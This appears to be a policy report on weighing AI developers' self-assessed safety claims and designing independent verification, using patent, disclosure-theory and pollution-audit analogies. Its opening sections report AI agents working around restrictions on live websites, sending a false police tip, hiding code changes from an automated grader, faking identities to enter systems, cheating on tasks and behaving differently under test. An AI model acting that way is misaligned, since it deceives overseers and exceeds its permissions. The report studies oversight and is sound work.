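Some of the most damaging facts about AI models have come from their developers. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

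In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which marked it as spam. The Business Times reported in October that police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". Voluntary disclosures are therefore not always prompt. Anthropic also had a practical reason to come forward in such cases, since the website owners could have discovered the actions themselves.

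Anthropic has also disclosed some things that nobody outside the company could have discovered. It states on its website that during some training exercises Claude hid changes to code from the automated system grading its work. The company then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 records of such sessions and asked for a summary, without mentioning the changes. The model disclosed them 96.2 per cent of the time. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. These examples count against the idea that developers simply hide bad news, but they don't show how much else a developer has found, because the developer chooses what to publish.

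Outside testers have caught similar behaviour. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its security tests, according to Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026). One agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems.

### A tracker and a report card

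Two projects each use a single method to compare many developers. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to show how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
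| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two Google models are almost 55 percentage points apart, so a company's name is a poor guide to how its models behave, much as an average essentiality rate is a poor guide to one owner's patents. A low rate could also partly reflect a model recognising the test, a concern METR raises. The tracker measures how often models cheat, so checking whether a developer had understated cheating would also require the developer's own figure for the same scenarios.

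The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June, sent it to seven experts and averaged their grades. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
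| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The reviewers wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and the index calls companies' public statements an unreliable guide to what they do. But its risk assessment grades reflect how widely a company tests and whether it lets outsiders take part. A company could test widely with outsiders and still reach a wrong conclusion about a model. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own views, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The index is therefore useful for comparing companies' practices, but it doesn't measure how often their safety claims are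 wrong.

### Why there is no error rate

Researchers measured over-declaration by sampling declared patents and checking each one. Nobody appears to have done the same for AI developers' claims. The cases above came to light because a number looked odd, a rule seemed broken, or a company invited a review, so they are not a basis for estimating how often developers' claims hold up.

Suppose developers publish 1,000 safety claims in a year, and critics test the 20 that look most doubtful and find 15 of them wrong. The critics have established only that at least 15 of the 1,000 claims are wrong and at least 5 are right, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.5 to 99.5 per cent. Reporting that three-quarters of the claims were false when tested would therefore be misleading. A random sample of 100 claims, checked perfectly, would give an estimate of the error rate with a margin of about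 ten percentage points either way.

Drawing that sample would be harder than it was for patents, because ETSI keeps a list of declarations and AI has no such list. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or refute. A system card may contain a hundred test results and one sentence on whether the model is safe, and it isn't obvious whether each result counts as a separate claim. Unlike a patent's essentiality, a claim that a model poses little risk may also have no agreed test, as METR found when Mythos 5 was too capable for its tasks to measure.

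*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) came closer to a systematic check. It applied one fixed reporting standard to every chemical and biological benchmark in the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This method is fairer than a critic's list because it doesn't single out the tests that look wrong. But the paper assessed how fully the companies had reported their tests, not whether their conclusions were true, and these three reports were among the more detailed ones available.

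Longterm Wiki cites an August 2025 study that scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their commitments. The average was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored 83 per cent. These scores don't measure whether the companies' safety claims are accurate, since a company can keep a promise to test its models and still misjudge the results.

Counting cases also penalises developers that disclose more. Anthropic appears in more of these examples than any other developer, largely because it publishes long risk reports and lets METR examine them. Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, appears in none of the disputes because it has published no safety framework that outsiders could check its conduct against.

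## How much weight should a developer's own safety assessment carry?

It is better to judge a developer's safety claim by asking how likely the developer would have been to make the same claim if it were false than by borrowing a figure from patents. Nobody has measured how often AI developers' safety claims are wrong, and patent declarations are too different to provide an estimate. Even if only about three in ten declared patents are essential, it does not follow that outsiders should believe only three in ten safety claims.

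### Why the patent rate doesn't carry over

The comparison partly holds, because patent owners and AI developers both have private knowledge, prefer a particular answer, and face no routine independent check. A declaration can therefore be weak evidence even when the company making it is honest.

The definitions are much less alike. A patent is either essential or not under ETSI's single definition, which patent owners can't change, whereas safety is a matter of degree and each developer can change its own threshold. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that in other technologies experts agree on a standard and then test whether products meet it. In AI the tests came first, many of them from the companies that sell the models. Because there is little agreement about which test suits which purpose, a developer can choose its tests strategically.

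Unlike patents, which are public and usually stay the same once granted, most models and test logs are not public, and developers keep updating the models. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model, the software around it or the way people use it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, a problem patent examiners don't face.

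The researchers who ran the European Commission's pilot could compare examiners' verdicts with those of patent pools. AI has no similar set of models that everyone accepts as safe or dangerous. A disaster would show that a model was dangerous, but a dangerous model could go a year without causing one. Mistakes can also do more harm in AI, because a missed danger could kill people, whereas a phone maker that pays for a non-essential patent loses some money.

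Even without these differences, the essentiality rate would be the wrong measure to apply to safety claims. It is the share of declarations that are true, which depends on the patents owners held as well as how carefully they declared them. Suppose two AI developers each build ten models and call all of them safe. If nine of the first developer's models are safe and three of the second's are, then 90 per cent of the first developer's claims are true and 30 per cent of the second's. But neither developer's claims help anyone distinguish its safe models from its unsafe ones, because both call every model safe.

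The arithmetic of imperfect checks applies to AI as well as to patents. Two findings about patents are also worth testing on AI. The share of declared patents that were actually essential varied greatly between owners, which is a reason to judge each developer on its own record. Declarations that named a specific technical document were more often right than those that named only a standard, so detailed safety claims may deserve more trust than vague ones.

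### What the word "safe" is worth

Suppose outsiders think that a model like Tern 4, the invented model from earlier, has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, meaning that it is actually below its developer's threshold for biological weapons. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that the developer says "safe" 95 per cent of the time when that is true and 50 per cent of the time when it is false. The developer could be wrong that often without lying, because it could miss dangers or read ambiguous results favourably.

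Out of 1,000 such models, 700 are safe, and the developer calls 665 of them safe. It also calls 150 of the 300 dangerous models safe. Of its 815 claims of safety, 665, or 82 per cent, are true. The developer's claim therefore raises the estimated probability that a model is safe from 70 to 82 per cent. The claim's likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, slightly below the 2.2 for a pass from the pilot's patent examiners.

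The same developer is much more convincing when it reports a danger. It says "not safe" about 35 of the safe models and 150 of the dangerous ones, so that verdict lowers the chance that a model is safe from 70 to 19 per cent.

Suppose that outside testers check the claim, and that they are as accurate as the pilot's examiners, who confirmed 83 per cent of true claims and rejected 62 per cent of false ones. Tests of AI models could be more or less accurate. The testers would pass 552 of the 665 safe models and 57 of the 150 dangerous ones, so a model that passes has a 91 per cent chance of being safe. A model that fails has a 55 per cent chance of being safe, so outsiders should be less confident in it than they were before the developer said anything.

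The result depends heavily on how often the developer calls a dangerous model safe, as the table shows.

| How often the developer calls a dangerous model safe | Chance the model is safe after the claim | After the claim and a passed check | After the claim and a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 99% | 92% |
| 25% | 90% | 95% | 71% |
| 50% | 82% | 91% | 55% |
| 75% | 75% | 87% | 45% |
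| 95% | 70% | 84% | 39% |

In the bottom row, the developer is as likely to call a dangerous model "safe" as a safe one, so its claim is no evidence of whether the model is safe. The same is true of a developer that calls every model "safe". Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the truth, and a neutral signal should not change anyone's estimate.

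If a developer has never reported a danger, outsiders cannot tell from its record whether it has built only safe models or would never admit to a dangerous one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both placed models in a higher risk category, even though doing so put them at some disadvantage. This is some evidence that they don't automatically call their models safe, though it doesn't show how many dangers they have missed.

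The calculation also assumes that the starting figure of 70 per cent was set without relying on the developer's claim. Someone who already thinks well of Tern 4 because of its system card would count the same evidence twice.

The assumption that the outside testers' mistakes are unrelated to the developer's is more fragile. Testers who reuse the developer's tasks and prompts will tend to miss the same dangers, and a model that hides an ability from one group may hide it from the other. A check as accurate as the pilot wrongly passes 114 of the 300 dangerous models. In the worst case, all 114 are among the 150 that the developer called safe, and a pass then raises the estimated chance that the model is safe only from 82 to 83 per cent.

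Whether 91 per cent is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good. Release is then worthwhile only if the odds of safety are better than 100 to 1. After the developer's claim and one pass, the odds are just under 10 to 1. Reaching 100 to 1 would take four passes, all from checks with unrelated errors. A phone maker deciding whether to pay for a patent can act on much weaker evidence, because it risks little more than the royalty and the cost of a dispute.

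### What silence can reveal

Economists have studied what buyers can learn from a better-informed seller who may keep quiet but may not lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. A seller with seven would say "at least seven", because buyers will pay more for seven than for six. Buyers therefore take "at least six" to mean exactly six, and silence to mean an empty box. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's statement, the seller does best to reveal everything, a process called *unravelling*.

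If unravelling worked for AI, nobody would have to force developers to publish their results. Suppose everyone knows that Tern 4's developer tested the model on 50 hacking tasks. If the model had solved none, the developer would publish that. If it had solved one, the developer would publish that too, so that nobody suspected it had solved more, and the same reasoning applies to every score up to 49. Only a developer whose model had solved all 50 would have nothing to gain by publishing.

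This works only if false statements are ruled out and claims are easy to publish and check. AI developers meet these conditions only in part, because California's ban on false statements exempts reasonable mistakes and checking a risk claim takes a lot of work. Publishing also has drawbacks. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, and a full account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one, so a developer's silence may have an innocent explanation.

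The audience must also know that the developer has a result to withhold. Suppose that only half of developers run a certain test, that the test is perfectly accurate, and that 70 per cent of models are safe. Out of 1,000 developers, 350 have a good result and publish it. The other 650 stay silent: 150 have a bad result and 500 never ran the test, 350 of whom have safe models. A silent developer's model therefore has a 54 per cent chance of being safe, which is lower than the original 70 per cent but far above the zero that full unravelling would imply. A developer with a bad result can pass as one that never tested, and a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to test. If every developer had to run the test and say that it had done so, those with bad results could no longer pass as untested.

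Unravelling often fails, and the reasons are a main theme of Dranove and Jin's review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010). One reason is that people infer too little from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a developer left out.

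Readers also have limited time. Milgrom analysed a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data and found that the seller will report the most favourable items. The buyer should then assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishes the best five. Those five average about 86, and the lowest is about 76. A reader who assumes that the other 15 are spread evenly below 76 will correctly estimate the overall average as 50, but only if they know that there were 20 tests.

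### When talk is cheap

A developer's statement that its model is safe can be too vague for anyone to check. As an example of a vague claim, Grossman describes a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Nobody can prove the doctor wrong, because "best" has no agreed meaning.

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it carries no penalty in itself, whether or not it is true. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such statements can still inform people. In one example, an employer doesn't know how able a worker, Sally, is. If Sally would be unhappy in a job that didn't fit her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, she will always claim to be able, and the employer learns nothing. Similarly, if a developer wants to release its model no matter how dangerous it is,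 the developer will always claim that the model is safe, and others learn nothing from the claim.

Most developers' interests probably conflict only partly with the public's. They want to sell their models but don't want a catastrophe, which would ruin the company and could harm its own staff. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when interests partly conflict, the better-informed side in effect reports only a broad category.

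Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a regulator wants to set safeguards at the level that matches. The developer would prefer them 10 points lower. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer of a model at 60 would report 50. The regulator would learn to add 10, the developer would then report 40, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from exact figures.

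A developer can still report truthfully in two broad categories, however, such as "low" for anything below 70 and "high" for anything above it. The regulator responds to "low" with safeguards at 35 and to "high" with safeguards at 85, the middle of each range. The developer of a model at 60 wants safeguards at 50, which is closer to 35 than to 85, so it truthfully says "low". The developer of a model at 80 wants 70, which is closer to 85, so it truthfully says "high". At exactly 70, the developer wants 60, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no reason to prefer either word.

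If the developer wants safeguards *b* points lower than the regulator does, the boundary falls at

50 + 2*b*

When *b* is 10, "low" covers 70 per cent of the scale, and when *b* reaches 25 it covers the whole scale, so the developer rates every model "low". A rating of "low risk" therefore does not necessarily mean that a model is near the bottom of the scale. The more a developer's interests differ from the public's, the wider the range of danger its "low" rating is likely to cover.

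This may be too pessimistic, since Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less in practice than the theory predicts. They also reject the idea that listeners should ignore all cheap talk. Listeners usually start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" It is sensible to read a system card the same way.

A seller can also back a vague claim with money. Grossman describes a lawyer who offers to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. The client doesn't have to judge the lawyer's skill, because the result is easy to observe. An AI developer could similarly agree to pay for any harm its model causes. This works for ordinary failures but less well for disasters, because once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the developer, any further harm costs it nothing more. *Catastrophic Liability* compares AI with nuclear power, where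 an accident could cause more harm than any industry can pay for. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available.

### Which claims deserve the most weight

Both theories and the worked example imply that a claim deserves more weight the less likely the developer would be to make it if it were false. The table applies this test to statements that might appear in Tern 4's system card.

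| Statement | Would the developer make it if it were false? | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "The model has crossed our threshold for cyberattacks, so we are delaying its release." | Unlikely, because the statement is costly | The danger is probably real |
| "The model solved 14 of these 50 tasks, with ten attempts at each." The card includes the tasks and prompts. | Unlikely, because others could rerun the test | The score is probably right |
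| "Our filters blocked 99 per cent of dangerous requests in an internal test." | Possibly, because only the company has the records | The claim has some weight, and more if lying carries a serious penalty |
| "The model is safe to release." | Quite possibly | Very little |

Admissions against interest come first because readers can give them weight without checking them. In the worked example, a report of danger had a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which moved the estimate much further than a report of safety did. But an admission deserves this much weight only if it harms the developer's interests and no outsider was about to reveal the danger anyway. Admitting one danger is also not evidence that there are no others.

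Specific, reproducible results come next, because others can check them and expose a developer that invents a score. Even an accurate score may mislead, because the developer chose the test and decided what to conclude from it. A reader can therefore accept the score and still reject the conclusion. When Google recalculated Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on research tasks, for instance, the score rose almost fivefold, but Google kept the same conclusion.

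General assurances should carry the least weight. They are still some evidence of safety, because a developer that had found an obvious and serious danger might hesitate to give one. They are most likely to mislead when a model is close to a threshold.

### The developers' case for testing their own models

AI developers argue that their own teams are well placed to judge their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, says that outside assessments can complement internal ones but cannot replace them. Internal teams know how the company built the model, while few outside organisations can test one rigorously and securely. Few experts understand both a field such as biology and how to draw out a model's full abilities.

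Outsiders also face practical obstacles. To repeat a test exactly, they may need a nearly identical version of the model, the original prompts and the scoring rules. A company may be unwilling to share some of these. Outsiders also need enough time and computing power. Even then the results can differ, because a model does not always give the same answer to the same question. Giving outsiders a version with fewer safeguards also creates a security risk.

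Speed is another advantage. A developer can test a model during training and act on the result the same day, before any outsider has access. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that a model could escape control or be stolen while it is still in development. A review at release would be too late to prevent either.

These are good arguments for having developers test their models, but they don't show that the published conclusion is reliable. A developer can call a dangerous model safe because it missed the danger or because it noticed signs of danger and explained them away. Expertise reduces only the first kind of error. Suppose an expert internal team misses 20 per cent of dangerous models, and the company reads the evidence favourably in 37.5 per cent of the cases the team catches. The company then calls a dangerous model safe in

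0.20 + 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.50

or half of all cases, the figure in the worked example. If the company always reported what its team found, the figure would fall to 20 per cent, and its claim would raise the chance that the model is safe from 70 to 92 per cent. A pass from an outside check of the pilot's quality, with no claim from the developer, would raise it only to 84 per cent. With these numbers, an honest report from the internal team is the better evidence, but the company's published claim is worth less than the outside check.

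The Frontier Model Forum itself says that when outside reviewers repeat a test, they often find errors in how the company ran or scored it, or find that small changes to a prompt alter the result. Reviewers also find arguments that treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum suggests that targeted checks of the developer's work may be enough for models far from a threshold, while models near or above one may also need tests that outsiders design. A developer's own assessment deserves the most trust when a model is far below a threshold, because the internal team is less likely to face a doubtful result and the company has less reason to explain one away.

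## What verification design would correct the bias?

An outside check can correct a developer's bias only if the checker is free to report unfavorable findings. In many industries, companies choose and pay their own inspectors, so a strict inspector risks losing clients. The best evidence on how to remove this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

### Who appoints and pays the verifier

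Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor to measure their pollution in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. The regulator certified audit teams, made them requalify every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently writing reports without taking all the measurements.

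Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

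Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old rules and found that auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for soot and dust, where auditors reported 7 per cent of plants above the limit and the colleges found 59 per cent. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

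The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. Capping a few extreme readings reduces the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants that were not paying them, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors.

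The researchers tested the four changes as one package, so the trial does not show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because better-paid auditors could still take a plant's money for a good report if nobody repeated their measurements, and even with repeat measurements they would have a reason to build a reputation for leniency unless they were assigned at random. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

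Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors permanent in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. It also adopted checks on auditors' work and, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a predetermined fee.

AI evaluators are in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old rules. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Under the equivalent reform, developers would pay a levy into a central fund. A public body would appoint a *verifier*, an outside organisation that checks developers' claims, and pay it from that fund.

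Random assignment would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all making the same standard measurements, whereas a team that is good at testing a model's hacking skills may know nothing about biology. The public body would have to draw from the verifiers qualified for each kind of claim, and sometimes there might be only two. A developer could then guess which one it would get and try to stay on good terms with them. But random assignment would still prevent the main faults of Gujarat's old system, because the developer could not dismiss a verifier for a bad report or choose one for being cheap.

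### Which claims to check

A developer that chooses which claims to submit for checking will tend to leave out the doubtful ones, as patent owners do with patent pools. Suppose the system card for a hypothetical model, Tern 4, contains 100 checkable claims, 10 of them false. If the developer picks 20 for checking, it may pick none of the false ones. A random draw of 20 has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. Patent examiners in the European Commission's pilot caught 62 per cent of false claims. A verifier with the same detection rate would have about a 74 per cent chance of catching at least one false claim in the random draw.

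A random draw would also produce the error rate that nobody has measured for AI. But the most important claims shouldn't be left to chance, because a false claim about biological weapons could lead to deaths, which is far worse than misleading a customer with a false benchmark score. It makes more sense for the verifier to check every claim that places a model below a capability threshold and every claim about a safeguard that the release depends on, then draw randomly from the rest. The verifier could also check any claims that look suspicious, as long as it leaves them out of the error rate. The draw has to come after the developer has committed to its claims. Otherwise, the developer will take extra care only over the claims it knows the verifier will check.

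A verifier can also check a claim correctly and still miss the danger, which Brundage and colleagues call an *abstraction error*. For example, a developer's best-known model may have good safeguards while a more capable model, used only by its own staff, has few. Developers should have to list all their advanced models, including internal ones, before the draw. The verifier could then compare the list with the developer's computing records and ask about any large training run that matches no listed model.

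### What the developer hands over

The closest equivalent of a claim chart in AI is a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. Engineers already use safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case for the claim that Tern 4 is below its threshold for biological weapons might look like this.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would break the step |
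|---|---|---|
| The tests cover every difficult stage of making a weapon | A biologist's list of stages, matched to the tests | A difficult stage with no test |
| The testers brought out the model's best performance | Prompts, tools, number of attempts and full logs | Scores that were still rising when testing stopped |
| The scores put the model below the threshold | A pass mark set before testing | A pass mark set or changed afterwards |
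| The results apply to the released model | Records of each version | A more capable version at release |

A developer would write its safety case to persuade, as a patent owner does with a claim chart, so it should also have to list the evidence against each step of its argument and hand over the original test logs. Leaving out a bad result would then be a specific omission, which is easier to prove than excessive optimism.

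Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late unless verification is truly independent and records are made as events happen. A company can write a tidy argument after it has decided to release a model, but it will find it harder to alter logs saved automatically during testing.

Giving outsiders this much material risks leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, or that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. On-site reading already works for financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies. A summary is a weaker safeguard for the verifier, who would need to control the system that produces it. If a developer still withholds something essential, the verifier should publish a verdict of "could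 not verify" instead of accepting the developer's claim.

### Checking the checkers

A licence shows that a verifier is qualified, but not how often it is right. One remedy is to have two verifiers check the same claim without consulting each other. If each catches 62 per cent of false claims and their errors are unrelated, at least one will object to 86 per cent of them. But at least one will also object to 31 per cent of true claims, compared with 17 per cent for a single verifier. An objection should therefore be reviewed more closely before any penalty is imposed.

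Two verifiers who use the same method will make many of the same mistakes. A better design would have one repeat the developer's tests from the logs while the other writes new tests without seeing the developer's results. The first could find scoring errors or missing attempts, and the second could find abilities that the developer never tested for.

Two verifiers can agree and both be wrong. In Gujarat the colleges could measure the same chimney again and treat the result as close to the truth. Nobody can do that for the safety of an AI model, but an examiner could create cases with known answers. It could train a model to conceal a harmless skill that stands in for a dangerous one, or plant an error in a set of test logs. Verifiers would receive these cases mixed with sound ones, without knowing which were which.

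Measuring a catch rate of 62 per cent to within ten points would take about 94 planted flaws. That is more than a single verifier could handle in a year, though results could be accumulated over several years. A dozen would be enough to identify only a very poor verifier. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, so the measured rate would probably be too high.

Publishing each verifier's error rates beside its verdicts would help answer a common objection to audits, that a weak check gives false confidence. Brundage and colleagues point to a long-standing "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. A pass from a verifier that misses 38 per cent of false claims is still useful evidence, but readers need to know that rate. The fund could also pay verifiers more for accuracy on the planted cases,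 as Gujarat did for accurate readings. It should not pay a bonus for each failure they report, because that would reward them for rejecting true claims.

### Publishing failures and hearing appeals

Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work closely with companies, which could fix problems before the results are published. This makes sense for security holes that an attacker could use. But if the verifier publishes only the final result, a developer whose claim was false at first looks the same as one whose claim was true from the start. The verifier should publish both its first verdict and the result after repairs, and withhold dangerous details for as long as necessary.

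Developers also need a way to appeal. Of the 20 claims drawn from Tern 4's card, about 2 would be false and 18 true. A verifier with the pilot's error rates would reject 1.2 of the false claims and 3.1 of the true ones on average, so about seven in ten rejections would be mistakes. Fining developers for each rejection would mostly punish them for true claims. On appeal, a different verifier should check the claim, preferably without knowing that it was already rejected.

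As in patent pools, appeals would mostly correct wrongful rejections, because no developer will appeal a pass. To catch wrongful passes as well, the public body could send a random sample of passes to a second verifier, as Gujarat did with its auditors' readings.

### How large a penalty has to be

Let *c* be the probability that a verifier checks a claim, *d* the chance that it catches a false one, *F* the penalty and *G* the developer's gain from the false claim. A developer that cares only about money has no reason to make the claim if

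*c* × *d* × *F* > *G*

Suppose, as before, that a false claim about Tern 4 avoids a delay that would cost $20 million in sales. If verifiers check one claim in five and catch 62 per cent of the false ones, a false claim has a 12.4 per cent chance of leading to a penalty. For a false claim to lose money on average, the penalty must exceed $20 million divided by 0.124, or about $161 million.

| Claims checked | False claims caught | Penalty must exceed |
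|---|---|---|
| One in five | 62% | $161 million |
| One in five | 86% (two verifiers with unrelated errors) | $117 million |
| All | 62% | $32 million |
| All | 86% (two verifiers with unrelated errors) | $23 million |

The American state penalties are far below these figures. If one claim in five is checked, California's maximum of $1 million becomes an expected penalty of $124,000, less than 1 per cent of the gain. New York's $3 million for repeat violations becomes $372,000. The European Union can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which exceeds $161 million when turnover is above about $5.4 billion. The maximum fine could therefore deter the largest developers if the Commission were willing to impose it.

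Even these sums assume that every false claim a verifier catches leads to a fine. But a government would also have to prove the violation, and California exempts honest and reasonable mistakes. If only one caught claim in four led to a fine, the penalty would have to exceed $645 million.

It may be easier to take away the gain than to threaten such a fine. If the check comes before release, and the release waits until the developer has dealt with any failed claim, the developer profits only when the verifier misses the falsehood. The condition becomes

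*c* × *d* × *F* > (1 − *c* × *d*) × *G*

If the verifier checks every important claim and catches 62 per cent of the false ones, the penalty only has to exceed about $12 million. Holding up the release also works against honest mistakes, because nobody has to prove what the developer knew. But it would delay some safe models, since the verifier would wrongly reject 17 per cent of true claims. Appeals would therefore have to take days or weeks.

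The law would still need to fine developers that knowingly mislead a verifier. But if a penalty applies only to what a developer says, the developer can avoid it by saying less. The law therefore also has to specify which claims a developer must make.

### Rechecks after an update

Because developers keep changing their models and safeguards, a verdict should name the version, filters and tools it covers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would review slow-changing matters such as a company's management periodically, look again after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically.

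Small changes, such as giving the model a new tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model, can affect safety. To detect this, a verifier could send the same 200 dangerous requests after every update. If Tern 4's filters really block 99 per cent of such requests, about two should get through, and the chance of ten or more getting through would be less than one in 10,000. If ten did, the verifier would have good reason to repeat the full test. The requests would have to stay secret, because the developer could otherwise adjust the filters to block those 200 and little else.

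### Cost and staff

A literature search found no published figure for how much it costs to audit a leading AI developer or how many people it takes. Brundage and colleagues give only durations, from a few weeks for the lightest audit to several years for the most thorough.

Audits would probably be harder to staff than to fund, as a rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates. An audit by ten specialists working for six months, at $400,000 a year each including overheads, would cost $2 million. That is a tenth of the assumed gain from one false claim, and 0.4 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that California counts as a large developer. If each of the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025 needed two such audits a year, the work would occupy 120 specialists full-time.

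Finding those specialists would probably be harder than paying them, because AI developers want to hire the same people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors bring in subcontractors for skills they lack. They also want people to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, to protect the auditor's independence. That is reasonable, but it would shrink an already small pool. The shortage is another reason to check every important claim thoroughly and only a sample of the rest.

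### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* that describe how far readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | Length | Access | Ready for use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off, and a little internal information | Yes |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, records of decisions and staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026 |
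| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, and authority to examine any concern | Not yet |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything needed to detect active deception | Not yet |

They recommend the first level for advanced AI generally and the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading companies. Audits at these two levels can find mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception. This limitation matters less here because much of the expected bias comes from choices that a company can make honestly, such as how many attempts to allow. A second-level auditor repeats some of the company's tests and interviews staff about how they made decisions, which should reveal many of those choices. A first-level auditor relies more on what the company says.

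The levels measure how deep an audit goes, not whether the auditor is free to report what it finds. Gujarat's auditors had all the access they needed and still filed false reports. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and call for standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body with government-approved standards that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

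### Industry practice and the European code

The Frontier Model Forum suggests lighter checks for models far from a threshold. This would save scarce experts' time, but if the developer decides how close its model is to the threshold, the claim that most needs checking also determines how thorough the check will be. A verifier should make that first judgement itself, perhaps by running a short set of its own tests.

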